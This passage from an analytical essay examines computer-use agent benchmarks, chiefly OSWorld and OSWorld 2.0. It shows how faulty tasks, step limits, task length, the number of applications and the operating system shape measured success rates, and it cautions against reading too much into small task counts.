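Under the simple model, with every task assumed solvable, halving the rate of lasting errors to 0.6% per step would raise success at nine steps from 90% to 95%. Anthropic's models gained roughly as much from a repaired zoom tool and a higher token limit. A gain in reliability that would greatly improve an agent's performance on a task of several hours may therefore be indistinguishable on OSWorld from the effects of set-up and chance. Real tasks will depart from the model, but a flat score on short tasks is not evidence that reliability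 has stopped improving.

### Faulty tasks

A growing share of the remaining failures also comes from flawed tasks. Epoch AI found serious errors in roughly 10% of the benchmark's tasks. One reviewer inspected every task, and a second checked a random sample.

Some of these errors cause correct work to be marked as a failure. In one task, the agent must calculate the middle price in a table, and the stored answer is 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. In another, the user asks for rental cars at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the check also requires the time to be noon on both days, and the user never mentioned a time.

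Other errors let poor work pass. In one task, a user finds a spreadsheet's cells too big and asks to zoom out a little, but the check accepts any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. An error rate of 10% therefore doesn't cap scores at exactly 90%. Intelligence Indeed's agent, a framework that can run code, has the best official result, 90.2%. Either the true ceiling is slightly above 90%, later repairs have raised it, or the agent passed some faulty tasks by chance.

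The highest achievable score can also change even if the tasks stay the same, because about 10% of them depend on live websites. The check for one hotel search looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page structure, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible.

Ambiguous instructions are a separate problem and are harder to count. One task asks the agent to align a text box to the right, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On some slides, it is also unclear which of several grouped boxes the user means. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was usable. A model that succeeds at more of these tasks has become better at guessing what the designers wanted, which is useful in an assistant but has little to do with operating a computer for longer without failing.

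When a model uses a script, a task's reference step count overstates the number of steps the model has to carry out. Scripts save the most clicking on spreadsheet tasks, which are among the longest in the benchmark, so a model that uses Python gains most on the tasks with the highest reference step counts. A curve plotted against reference steps would look flatter, and readers could easily mistake this for a better ability to carry out long tasks. Even agents without a code tool sometimes use Python. Epoch AI observed Claude Sonnet 4 installing two Python packages for a task that asked for contact details in a spreadsheet.

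### What a ceiling near 90% does to the slope

The agent from the earlier example has a true slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of one hour, on a benchmark where faulty tasks cap the score at 90% at every length. The table compares it with an older agent whose curve has the same shape but a 50% horizon of five minutes. For each agent, it shows the scores a tester would measure at one and ten minutes, and the slope of a logistic curve through those two points.

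| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measured success at 1 minute | 75% | 89% |
| Measured success at 10 minutes | 30% | 77% |
| Slope, ignoring the ceiling | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Slope, assuming a ceiling of 92% | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Slope, assuming a ceiling of 90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Slope, assuming a ceiling of 89% | 1.02 | 1.46 |

If the tester ignores the ceiling that faulty tasks put on the success rate, the slope appears to fall by more than half between the two generations, even though the curve has only shifted. This bias grows with the agent's ability, because faulty tasks cause only a small share of a weak agent's failures but most of a strong agent's failures on short tasks.

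In principle, the tester can correct for the ceiling by dividing each success rate by it before fitting the curve. A rough guess at the ceiling is enough for the older agent. For the newer one, moving the assumed ceiling by only three points changes the result from 0.69 to 1.46, and nobody knows OSWorld's ceiling that precisely. Noise in the scores, which the table leaves out, would widen the range further.

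Splitting Fable 5's results by how long the tasks take humans would therefore still be useful, mainly for showing its success rate on the longer tasks. But the split could not show whether the decline with task length had flattened since 2024 unless someone first removed the faulty tasks one by one. Laboratories have meanwhile begun to report results on tests with longer tasks. Anthropic used OSWorld 2.0 to measure computer use in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's results on it in September.

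## Success on tasks of an hour or more, and the effect of step limits

*OSWorld 2.0* has the main published results on how computer-use agents' success varies with human completion time on tasks of an hour or more. The results cover four models, all from the first half of 2026. Yuan and colleagues sorted the benchmark's 108 tasks into five groups by the time a skilled person would need. Each model worked at its highest reasoning setting with a limit of 500 steps, and the scores are the percentage of tasks completed, with no partial credit.

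| Human time | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The task counts are too small to support Yuan and colleagues' claim that task length is a hard limit for current agents, which they base on all four models scoring zero on the longest tasks. GPT-5.5's percentages correspond to 6, 4, 4, 1 and 0 completed tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 16% in the longest group would still fail all 17 tasks about one time in twenty, so a score of zero is compatible with any true rate up to about 16%. That is almost the rate that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 reached on tasks of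 90 to 137 minutes. Combining the four models adds little evidence because they all attempted the same 17 tasks, and a faulty check could make all four fail the same task.

The decline with task length is probably real. GPT-5.5 completed 14 of the 70 tasks under 137 minutes but only one of the 38 longer ones. If length made no difference, chance would produce so few successes on the longer tasks only about 1% of the time.

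A gradual decline fits these results as well as a collapse does. If GPT-5.5 follows a logistic curve with a slope of 1, and each group is placed at the middle of its time range, a 50% horizon of about 11 minutes reproduces its total number of completed tasks. That curve predicts about 8, 3, 2, 1 and 1 completed tasks in the five groups, close to the actual 6, 4, 4, 1 and 0. An agent on this curve would have about a 50% chance of completing none of the 17 longest tasks. The data are also compatible with a considerably steeper curve, so they don't establish a slope.

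The counts are slightly uncertain. The paper's split by task length implies that GPT-5.5 completed 15 tasks and Opus 4.7 completed 14, but its table of overall outcomes gives 14 for GPT-5.5 and 15 for Opus 4.7. In groups of about 20 tasks, one task changes the success rate by roughly five percentage points.

### What human time leaves out

Length explains only part of what makes these tasks hard. Yuan and colleagues also rated each task's difficulty for agents by the average partial score of five models, counting a task as easy above 0.7 and hard below 0.3. Of the tasks that take a person more than two hours, 76% were hard for agents. Of those that take less than half an hour, 44% were still hard and only 11% were easy, though the percentages imply that this group has just nine tasks, four of them hard and one easy.

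Some of these short tasks require an agent to follow a moving screen or check an edited video by eye, which people do easily. Longer tasks took agents more steps, but success also depended on visual demands like these. Yuan and colleagues conclude that METR's findings on software tasks apply only partially to computer use. Failures on tasks that are quick for people also make a fitted curve of success against task length shallower, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's data.

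Scoring problems also affected the first release. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour in each run, and people then checked the labels. According to these labels, a mismatch between the agent's work and what the environment or scorer recorded plausibly contributed to a failure in 43 of Opus 4.7's 108 runs and 46 of GPT-5.5's. In one task, a student applying for a visa document had a bank certificate for $12,000, which was too little. Opus 4.7 noticed the shortfall, asked the simulated user about it, checked a corrected certificate for $18,000 and submitted the application, but it lost points because the scoring script mishandled the format of a correct answer. If longer tasks have more checks, such faults would affect them more often and make the decline in success with task length look too steep.

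### Totals since June 2026

When she presented *OSWorld 2.0* in September 2026, Yuan still said that accuracy was lower on tasks that take humans longer. For models released since June, however, the published scores combine all task lengths. The benchmark's designers also issued a revised release in August, and Anthropic tested its models on that release with later corrections, including some that Anthropic had reported.

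The table gives the main totals at the 500-step limit, with each model at its highest available effort. Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark's development, keeps a leaderboard called *OSWorld 2.0* that doesn't label which release each score comes from. Meta's own score for its Muse Spark 1.3 model comes from Steel.dev.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Release | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
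| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | June | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | June | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | not labelled | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | not labelled | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | not labelled | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | August | Meta |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1% | 72.9% | August, corrected | Anthropic |
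| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6% | 75.4% | August, corrected | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | August, corrected | Anthropic |

Anthropic's three scores are the easiest to compare because they share the same tasks, effort level and grader, and each is an average of five runs. The grader is an AI model that judges results a script cannot check, which account for about 12% of the score. It was Claude Opus 4.8 for Anthropic's scores and Sonnet 4.6 for the June results. Anthropic's safeguards stopped both Fable models on some tasks, which were scored as zero, so their figures are probably too low.

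Snorkel AI's leaderboard has two entries for Claude Opus 5 at the same effort level, with scores of 44.33% and 31.43%. Neither score can come from a single run in which all 108 tasks received a score, because the nearest possible rates are 44.44% (48 tasks completed) and 31.48% (34 tasks). The scores match 43 of 97 tasks and 33 of 105. If Opus 5 failed all 11 tasks missing from the higher entry, its rate would be 39.8%, almost exactly what Anthropic measured on the corrected August release.

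Missing tasks cannot explain the whole difference, since the higher entry also has ten more completed tasks. Opus 5 also appears twice at each lower effort level, with partial scores at least four points apart in every pair. This suggests two series of runs under different conditions, and the August corrections are a plausible cause. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published before the August release, reports 70.6%, while Anthropic's later test on the corrected tasks produced 75.4%. Although the card calls the 70.6% a success rate, it is a partial score, not a completion rate like Opus 4.8's 20.6%.

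A like-for-like comparison still shows a large gain. Steel.dev lists a partial score of 55.7% for Opus 4.8 from the same system card, against 70.6% for Opus 5. Individual completion rates are noisier. In the higher series of Opus 5 runs on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the completion rate fell from 36.9% at the "high" effort level to 33.3% at the next level up, although the partial score rose from 68.9% to 73.1%.

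The newest scores are higher again, but they come from another version of the benchmark. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists partial scores of 89.3% for Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the OSWorld 2.1 tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI had reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the offline tasks of the August release, so the change of version and set-up raised its score by about seven points. Fable 5.2's lead over Fable 5.1, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld 2.1, is a better measure of recent progress. Anthropic's comparison gives no completion rates, and a model with a partial score near 90% could still have left many tasks unfinished.

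Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional work, also has only overall scores available for recent models. OpenAI reports 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a revised version of the exam, Snorkel AI lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5%. These figures don't show whether any of the gains came from the hardest tier. The exam is also an imperfect measure of computer use, since graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of its public tasks.

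### What a total leaves open

Fable 5.1's completion rate on OSWorld 2.0 was 41.7%, equivalent to 45 of the 108 tasks. Since 70 tasks take a person less than 137 minutes, Fable 5.1 could have reached this total without completing any of the longer ones. The table shows three ways for an agent to complete 45 tasks. The first column uses GPT-5.5's approximate logistic curve, which has a slope of 1, shifted to a 50% horizon of about 59 minutes.

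| Human time | Curve shifts | Gains only below 137 minutes | No decline with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 72% | 64% | 42% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 46% | 64% | 42% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 34% | 64% | 42% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 28% | 0% | 42% |
| 163 to 360 minutes | 18% | 0% | 42% |

If the curve has only shifted, Fable 5.1 should complete about three of the 17 longest tasks. Five runs per task would not give a precise estimate, but they would easily distinguish the last two columns. To make this comparison possible, Anthropic would only need to publish its results for each task. A Stanford archive, *OSWorld 2.0*, has task-level results for eight systems, which anyone can match to the tasks' estimated human times.

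### Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5

Comparing short and long benchmarks suggests, though only indirectly, that success falls less steeply with task length for Claude Opus 5 than for Opus 4.8. On the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% and Opus 5 scored 83.4%. On the longer tasks of OSWorld 2.0, completion rose from 20.6% to between 31.4% and 44.3%, depending on the entry.

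If an agent can do every task and its hazard is constant, the logarithm of its success rate at a given task length is proportional to the hazard. Raising long-task success from 20.6% to 31.4% changes the logarithm from −1.58 to −1.16, so the hazard must have fallen to 73% of its old value. On short tasks, the logarithm should then go from −0.180 to −0.132, which is a success rate of 88%. A logistic curve that shifts without changing its slope predicts a slightly higher short-task success rate, because the odds of success rise by the same factor at every length.

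| Opus 5's completion of OSWorld 2.0 | Short tasks: constant hazard | Short tasks: logistic curve | Constant hazard, ceiling of 90% | Logistic curve, ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.4% | 88% | 90% | 85% | 86% |
| 39.6% | 90% | 93% | 86% | 87% |
| 44.3% | 91% | 94% | 87% | 88% |

Opus 5's actual result of 83.4% is 4 to 11 points below the predictions made without the ceiling. Those predictions are calculated as if all tasks in a benchmark were the same length. Accounting for the range of task lengths in OSWorld 2.0 would raise the constant-hazard predictions by about a point.

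Much of the gap disappears if faulty tasks cap scores at 90%. Opus 4.8 was then already completing about 93% of the sound tasks, so even a large cut in its remaining failures could add only a few points. Under this cap, Opus 5 falls 2 to 5 points short. Scores vary by a point or two between repeated runs, and the two models' short-task scores may also come from different set-ups. The remaining gap in the first row is within that noise. The gaps in the other two rows are harder to dismiss, but those long-task scores probably include gains from the August corrections.

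A shift fits an earlier pair of models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, much better. Their scores are further below the ceiling. R&D World (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 78.7% on OSWorld-Verified, and GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of OSWorld 2.0 in the June tests. Given Opus 4.8's 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a constant hazard predicts that it would score 83% on OSWorld-Verified, almost exactly its observed score. A logistic curve predicts 86% to 87%. The two models come from different companies and use different tools, so this agreement could be luck. Still, the shift fails first where the ceiling matters most, as expected.

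Fable 5 did better than Opus 5 on the short tasks but worse on the long ones. On the short tasks, Fable 5 scored 86.0% in the official test and 85.0% in Anthropic's own, both above Opus 5's official 83.4%. On the long tasks, which both models ran under identical conditions, Fable 5 scored 36.1% and Opus 5 scored 39.6%. This suggests that models can differ in their balance between short and long tasks, but Anthropic's safeguards lowered Fable 5's long-task score, and the 3.5-point gap is small enough that they could account for all of it.

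The results from Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are therefore stronger evidence that success on long tasks improved than that success now falls less as tasks get longer. A short-task benchmark with a known ceiling, or a breakdown of Opus 5's results by task length, would show whether the decline also became smaller.

### How a step limit steepens the curve

A step limit can distort the long end of the curve as much as a ceiling distorts the short end. It turns a run into a failure if the agent is still working when its steps run out, even if it would have finished the task correctly. Let S(L) be the success rate without a limit on tasks of length L, and let P(L) be the share of successful runs that would finish within the limit. The measured success rate is then

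measured success = S(L) × P(L)

On short tasks, P(L) is close to 1 and the limit has no effect. As tasks get longer, both factors fall, so the measured curve is steeper than the true one.

For example, a hypothetical agent has a true slope of 1 and a 50% horizon of one hour, and it typically needs two steps for each minute of human work. About two thirds of tasks need between 0.6 and 1.65 times that many steps.

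| Human time | No limit | 300 steps | 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 67% | 64% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 48% | 34% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 22% | 6% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 3% | under 1% |
| Slope between 15 minutes and 2 hours | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

The same agent has an apparent slope of 2.0 under the tighter step limit and 1.3 under a limit twice as high. Comparing an old model at 150 steps with a new one at 300 would make the new model's curve look flatter even if the two models were identical. The typical limit has risen from 15 steps in 2024 to 500 on OSWorld 2.0, although the tasks have also become longer.

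A model can also complete more long tasks within the step limit by combining several actions in one step or replacing clicks with a script. Its measured success rate then falls less steeply as tasks get longer. This helps anyone who has to work within the limit, but it doesn't mean the model has become less likely to make a lasting error.

### Step limits on OSWorld 2.0

Snorkel AI's leaderboard gives scores for several models at three limits. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with the partial score in brackets.

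| Model | 150 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% (46.7%) | 13.0% (49.5%) | 13.0% (49.5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.6% (20.3%) | 13.0% (39.8%) | 13.9% (49.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6% (20.0%) | 6.5% (35.8%) | 8.3% (41.5%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.9% (7.1%) | 4.6% (14.4%) | 4.6% (22.1%) |
| MiniMax M3 | 1.9% (8.2%) | 3.7% (16.6%) | 4.6% (22.3%) |

With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 appears almost three times as successful as Opus 4.7, but the two are about equal when the limit is 500. Most of the difference at 150 steps arises because GPT-5.5 needs fewer steps. It combines actions and relies heavily on code, so it averages 95 steps per task. Opus 4.7 took one action per step in these runs and averaged 318, so the 150-step limit stopped it partway through most tasks.

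Between 300 and 500 steps, Opus 4.7 completed only one more task, although its partial score rose by nine points. It spent most of the extra time on work that still contained an error or omission at the end. Even at 500 steps, the behaviour labels mark 26 of its 108 runs as substantially limited by steps or time. If it had completed all 26 with unlimited steps, its completion rate would have been about 38%, but that is a very generous upper bound given how little it gained from the last 200 steps.

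GPT-5.5 had only one such run, so the step limit cannot explain why it failed all 17 of the longest tasks. The limit can explain at most a little of GPT-5.5's decline on tasks over 137 minutes. Opus 4.7 shows nearly the same split by length, so most of its decline probably has other causes too.

The step limit probably matters even less for the strongest later models when they combine several actions in one step. Opus 4.8 averaged only 103 steps per task this way, although it sent 482 separate commands to the computer. It completed 20.6% of tasks, compared with 18.5% when it took one action per step. Opus 4.7 gained more, rising from 13.9% to 18.2%. Some of this gain may come from having more room under the limit, but combining actions also changes how a model plans, so the comparison doesn't isolate the limit's effect.

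Yutori's Navigator n2, a newer agent, shows a similar pattern in its partial scores. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) lists them as 45.5% at 150 steps, 62.0% at 300 and 65.2% at 500. The gain falls from 16.5 points for the first increase in steps to 3.2 for the second.

### A case where the limit caused most of the failures

On another benchmark, doubling the step limit changed the result completely. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 long web tasks, many built from people's browsing histories. In a typical task, the agent must find ten knee surgeons in New York, open each one's profile page, and enter their details in a spreadsheet. Agents work on the live internet, and an AI judge checks about six requirements per task. The judge agreed with human reviewers 93% of the time on whether an agent had met every requirement.

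Jang and colleagues first stopped every run after 100 steps. They grouped the tasks by difficulty, based mainly on how many stages and websites each task involves, so the difficulty levels are only a rough substitute for length.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45 | 97.8% | 80.0% | 82.2% |
| Medium | 46 | 71.7% | 58.7% | 50.0% |
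| Hard | 109 | 11.0% | 3.7% | 1.8% |

The step limit accounted for at least half of the drop from easy to hard tasks in these results. Opus 4.6 reached the limit in 39% of its runs, and when Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps, its overall success rose from 44.5% to 76.5%. Even if it completed every easy and medium task with 200 steps, it must also have completed at least 62 of the 109 hard ones, or 57%.

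The success rate climbed steadily from 50.5% by step 120 to 59.5% by step 150 and 67.0% by step 180. It then rose 9.5 points over the last 20 steps, to 76.5%. About half of this jump probably reflects runs that had met every requirement but were still going when the limit stopped them. Jang and colleagues calculate that Opus 4.6 would reach 86.0% if every unfinished run eventually succeeded. Since 29 runs (14.5%) hit the limit, this figure implies that about ten of them already counted as successes.

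At least 14% of tasks failed for reasons that more steps would not have fixed. Opus 4.6 sometimes collected the information but stopped without producing the document the user asked for. In one task about clinical trials, it switched from the browser to a script that didn't work and produced nothing. GPT-5.4 sometimes wrote a detailed plan and then stopped after only a few steps, so a higher limit would not have helped in those cases either.

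The gain from 100 to 200 steps on Odysseys resembles Opus 4.7's gain on OSWorld 2.0, where its completion rate almost tripled when the step limit rose from 150 to 300. In both cases, many tasks needed more steps than the lower limit allowed. Raising Opus 4.7's limit further, to 500 steps, helped much less, perhaps because OSWorld 2.0 has about 27 checks per task, and an agent that has missed a requirement may never notice, even with more steps.

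A weaker model gained nothing from the extra steps. On 76 of the hard Odysseys tasks, Opus 4.6 rose from about 10% at step 100 to 64.5% at step 200, while Qwen 3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, stayed at one completed task. About nine in ten of Qwen's runs ended before reaching the higher limit. The gap between the two models grew from nine points at 100 steps to 63 points at 200. A tight limit can therefore make a strong model and a weak one look similarly poor on long tasks, and hide a large improvement from one generation to the next.

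## Success by number of applications

Long tasks often involve several programs, and adding a program may lower an agent's success more than the extra time alone would. OSWorld results up to January 2026 give no sign that this loss has shrunk. The official scores of later models combine single- and multi-application tasks, so they don't show whether the loss is smaller for the newest models.

### Single- and multi-application tasks in OSWorld

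Of OSWorld's 369 tasks, 268 use one application and 101 use several. One multi-application task, from a 60-task sample in *VLAA-GUI* (2026), is to transfer data from a spreadsheet to a slide presentation.

| Agent | Single-application | Multi-application | Gap in points | Ratio of failure rates | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V, screenshots only, 15 steps | 5.0% | 6.0% | −1 | 0.99 | 0.8 |
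| GPT-4V, numbered boxes, 15 steps | 13.7% | 6.6% | 7 | 1.08 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 15 steps | 17.5% | 7.9% | 10 | 1.12 | 2.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 50 steps | 26.1% | 10.9% | 15 | 1.21 | 2.9 |
| ShowUI-Aloha (January 2026) | 67.9% | 37.6% | 30 | 1.94 | 3.5 |
| Students | 72.0% | 73.3% | −1 | 0.95 | 0.9 |

The results for GPT-4V and the students come from Xie and colleagues, those for Claude from Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*, and the remaining row from *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026). Most of the single-application rates are calculated from the published totals and task counts. The ratio of failure rates is the multi-application failure rate divided by the single-application failure rate. The odds factor is the odds of success on single-application tasks divided by the odds on multi-application tasks.

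All three measures of the loss rise down the table among the agents, but the early figures are very uncertain. GPT-4V with numbered boxes completed the equivalent of about seven multi-application tasks, so its true odds factor could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 5, and the range for ShowUI-Aloha is about 2 to 6. These results fit a constant loss and a growing loss equally well.

In 2024, the drop in success on multi-application tasks also depended on the model's input. With screenshots alone, GPT-4V did no worse on multi-application tasks than on single-application ones. Adding numbered boxes nearly tripled its success rate on single-application tasks but hardly changed it on multi-application tasks. The fairest comparison with GPT-4V's screenshot-only result, in the first row, is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also used screenshots alone. At the same limit of 15 steps, it did more than three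 times as well as GPT-4V on single-application tasks but completed only about two more multi-application tasks. The gap probably opened because models first improved at operating one program at a time.

ShowUI-Aloha completed more than three times the share of multi-application tasks that Claude completed with 50 steps. However, it learns from human demonstrations, so its results don't show progress in the underlying models alone. Its test also left out eight tasks. Judging by the counts, all eight were multi-application, and they are probably the eight Google Drive tasks that testers may skip.

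### Why the measures disagree as scores rise

As with short and long tasks, the percentage-point gap in success between single-application and multi-application tasks can widen or narrow even if the effect of using more applications stays the same, for example if it always divides the odds of success by three.

| Single-application success | Multi-application success | Gap in points | Ratio of failure rates |
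|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 25% | 25 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 75% | 15 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 97% | 2 | 2.9 |

The gap is largest in the middle of the scale, while the ratio of failure rates starts near 1 and rises steadily. From the second row to the third, the loss appears to shrink if measured by the gap but to grow if measured by the ratio. The odds factor stays at 3 in every row, which makes it the better measure for comparing generations, although faulty tasks can distort it near the top of the scale.

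An agent with the success rates in the third row would score 86% on the 361-task version of OSWorld, the same as the official score Yutori lists for Claude Fable 5. Fable 5's gap could therefore be half of ShowUI-Aloha's even if Fable 5 is no better at handling several applications.

Fable 5's overall success rate sets a lower bound on its success with multi-application tasks. Even if every task it failed was a multi-application task, it completed about 46% of them, well above ShowUI-Aloha's 38%. So success on these tasks has risen a great deal since 2024, whether or not the drop from single-application to multi-application tasks has changed. A Stanford archive has task-level results for 67 systems on the benchmark of Xie and colleagues, which anyone could use to calculate each system's success on the two kinds of task.

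### Office tasks with one, two and three applications

Two tests of office work divide their tasks more finely. *OfficeBench* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) has 300 tasks that need one, two or three applications, such as Word, Excel, email and a calendar. *OdysseyBench* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reuses these tasks in one set, OdysseyBench+, but spreads their details over several days of simulated conversation that the agent must search. A second set, OdysseyBench-Neo, has 302 new tasks. The agents use text commands such as "read Excel file" and never see a screen, so these tests measure planning and keeping track of information, but not the ability to click in the right place.

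| Test | Model | One | Two | Three | Odds factor, one to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeBench | GPT-4o | 64.5% | 60.0% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| OdysseyBench+ | GPT-4o | 47.3% | 42.1% | 15.2% | 5.0 |
| OdysseyBench+ | o3 | 72.8% | 70.5% | 30.4% | 6.1 |
| OdysseyBench+ | GPT-5 | 75.3% | 66.3% | 25.9% | 8.7 |
| OdysseyBench-Neo | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 47.9% | 45.6% | 3.6 |
| OdysseyBench-Neo | o3 | 68.3% | 60.6% | 59.1% | 1.5 |
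| OdysseyBench-Neo | GPT-5 | 61.7% | 56.3% | 53.8% | 1.4 |

On OdysseyBench+, the newer models have higher success rates than GPT-4o at every number of applications, but their rates fall at least as much as GPT-4o's between one application and three. On OdysseyBench-Neo, the drop almost disappears.

The OdysseyBench-Neo result is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. GPT-5 completed 14 more of the 171 three-application tasks than GPT-4o but eight fewer of the 60 single-application tasks, and that drop accounts for more than half of the narrowing, in percentage points, between the two success rates. The task selection also favours o3, because an automatic filter kept a new task only if o3 could solve it from a full description, although human reviewers could keep some that it failed. Removing tasks that o3 fails, however many applications they involve, makes its success rates more even,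 and probably does the same for GPT-5, which is from the same company. OdysseyBench+ kept all 300 of the original tasks, so its results are the better guide.

People's success rate falls little on either test as the number of applications increases. It was 96%, 96% and 88% on OfficeBench, and stayed between 90% and 92% on a sample of OdysseyBench-Neo.

### What an added application brings

An added application usually means more steps, more information to transfer, and another interface to operate. According to Epoch AI, multi-application tasks in OSWorld need more steps than most others, so part of their lower success rate is due to length.

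Task length doesn't explain the pattern on the office tests. On OdysseyBench+, successful runs averaged 6.3 steps with one application, 11.6 with two and 12.7 with three. o3's success fell by only two points when the second application nearly doubled the steps, but by 40 points when the third added about one step. These averages cover only successful runs, so they may leave out the longest three-application tasks, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

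A better explanation is that the designers made each three-application task by adding work to a two-application one. For example, in one two-application task, the agent must schedule a training session for everyone in a spreadsheet and create their calendar events. In the three-application version, it must also email each participant. An agent that forgets the emails fails, even if it does everything else correctly. The third application therefore adds a requirement, and a single-application task with one more requirement might be just as hard.

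Switching between applications seems to do little by itself to lower success. In OfficeBench, an agent normally has to issue a switch command before it can use another application's operations. When OfficeBench instead listed every operation at once, removing the need to switch, GPT-4o's success on tasks with two or three applications fell slightly, from 39.1% to 35.8%, while that of the open-weight model Llama 3 rose from 21.7% to 24.2%. If switching were the main obstacle, both models should have improved clearly.

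The effect of carrying information between applications is harder to isolate. *OSWorld 2.0* labels 46 of its 108 tasks as requiring the agent to combine evidence from several sources, but this category was not among the lowest-scoring. Agents scored lowest when they had to infer something unstated, keep track of many items, resolve conflicting records or notice changes partway through, all of which can happen inside a single program.

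Success also depends on the program. At 15 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 7.7% of tasks within a single office program and 7.9% of multi-application tasks. Its advantage on single-application tasks came entirely from other programs, such as the browser and the code editor. ShowUI-Aloha's success rate ranged from 91% in Chrome to 43% in the presentation program Impress. Comparing its multi-application tasks only with single-application office tasks, of which it completed 54%, lowers its odds factor from 3.5 to 1.9. Many multi-application tasks probably use office programs too, so some of the apparent loss from combining programs may come from the office programs themselves.

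This matters even more for OSWorld 2.0. Its tasks involve more applications than the original's (2.44 on average against 1.35), but 38 of the 108 need only one, and many of those require deep use of specialised creative, engineering or scientific software. The 202-step FreeCAD run, in which the agent rebuilt a machine part, earned a partial score of 0.35, compared with 0.76 for a run on the expense claim spread over five applications. OSWorld 2.0 splits its main results by human time and type of challenge, not by number of applications. Such a split could easily show no drop in success with more applications, because the single-application tasks are so demanding.

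*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) notes that office benchmarks mostly grade difficulty by measures such as the number of applications or steps, rather than measured human working time. To isolate the effect of an added application, a benchmark would need pairs of tasks that match in human time, number of requirements and type of program.

### Other operating systems and devices

An agent that is good at one set of programs may still struggle when a task adds an unfamiliar one. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 48 tasks on each of six platforms, plus 12 workflows that combine a desktop computer with an Android phone. The designers compared how many steps a person needs on each platform and revised tasks to keep the difficulty similar.

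| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% |
| Desktop and phone | 83.3% | 58.3% | 83.3% | 50.0% |

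All three models beat the human testers on Linux, but the best model result is 25.6 points below the testers' on macOS and 33.5 points below on iOS. People do about equally well on every system, so the tasks on Apple's systems are probably not much harder in themselves. Developers may have trained their models more on Linux desktops. If so, OSWorld scores would overstate how well agents work on other systems, because both versions of OSWorld run on Linux. Differences in the control software that passes clicks to each system could also account for some of the gap.

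These tasks took people an average of 67.5 steps but only 201 seconds each. On a plot of success against human time, the poor results on iOS would therefore look like failures on easy tasks, which make a fitted curve too shallow.

Results on the desktop-and-phone workflows suggest that combining two devices adds little difficulty beyond that of using each one. GPT-6 Astra completed 78% of tasks on average across Linux and Windows, and 77% on Android. If success on each device were independent, it would complete 60% of the combined workflows, and it completed 58%. The same calculation predicts 51% for Gemini 4 Argon, which completed 50%. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 83%, the same as humans and well above its predicted 60%. The close agreement for the first two models is partly luck, because there were only 12 workflows and each one changes the score by eight points. The agents also had up to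 650 steps for these workflows, compared with 300 for the rest.

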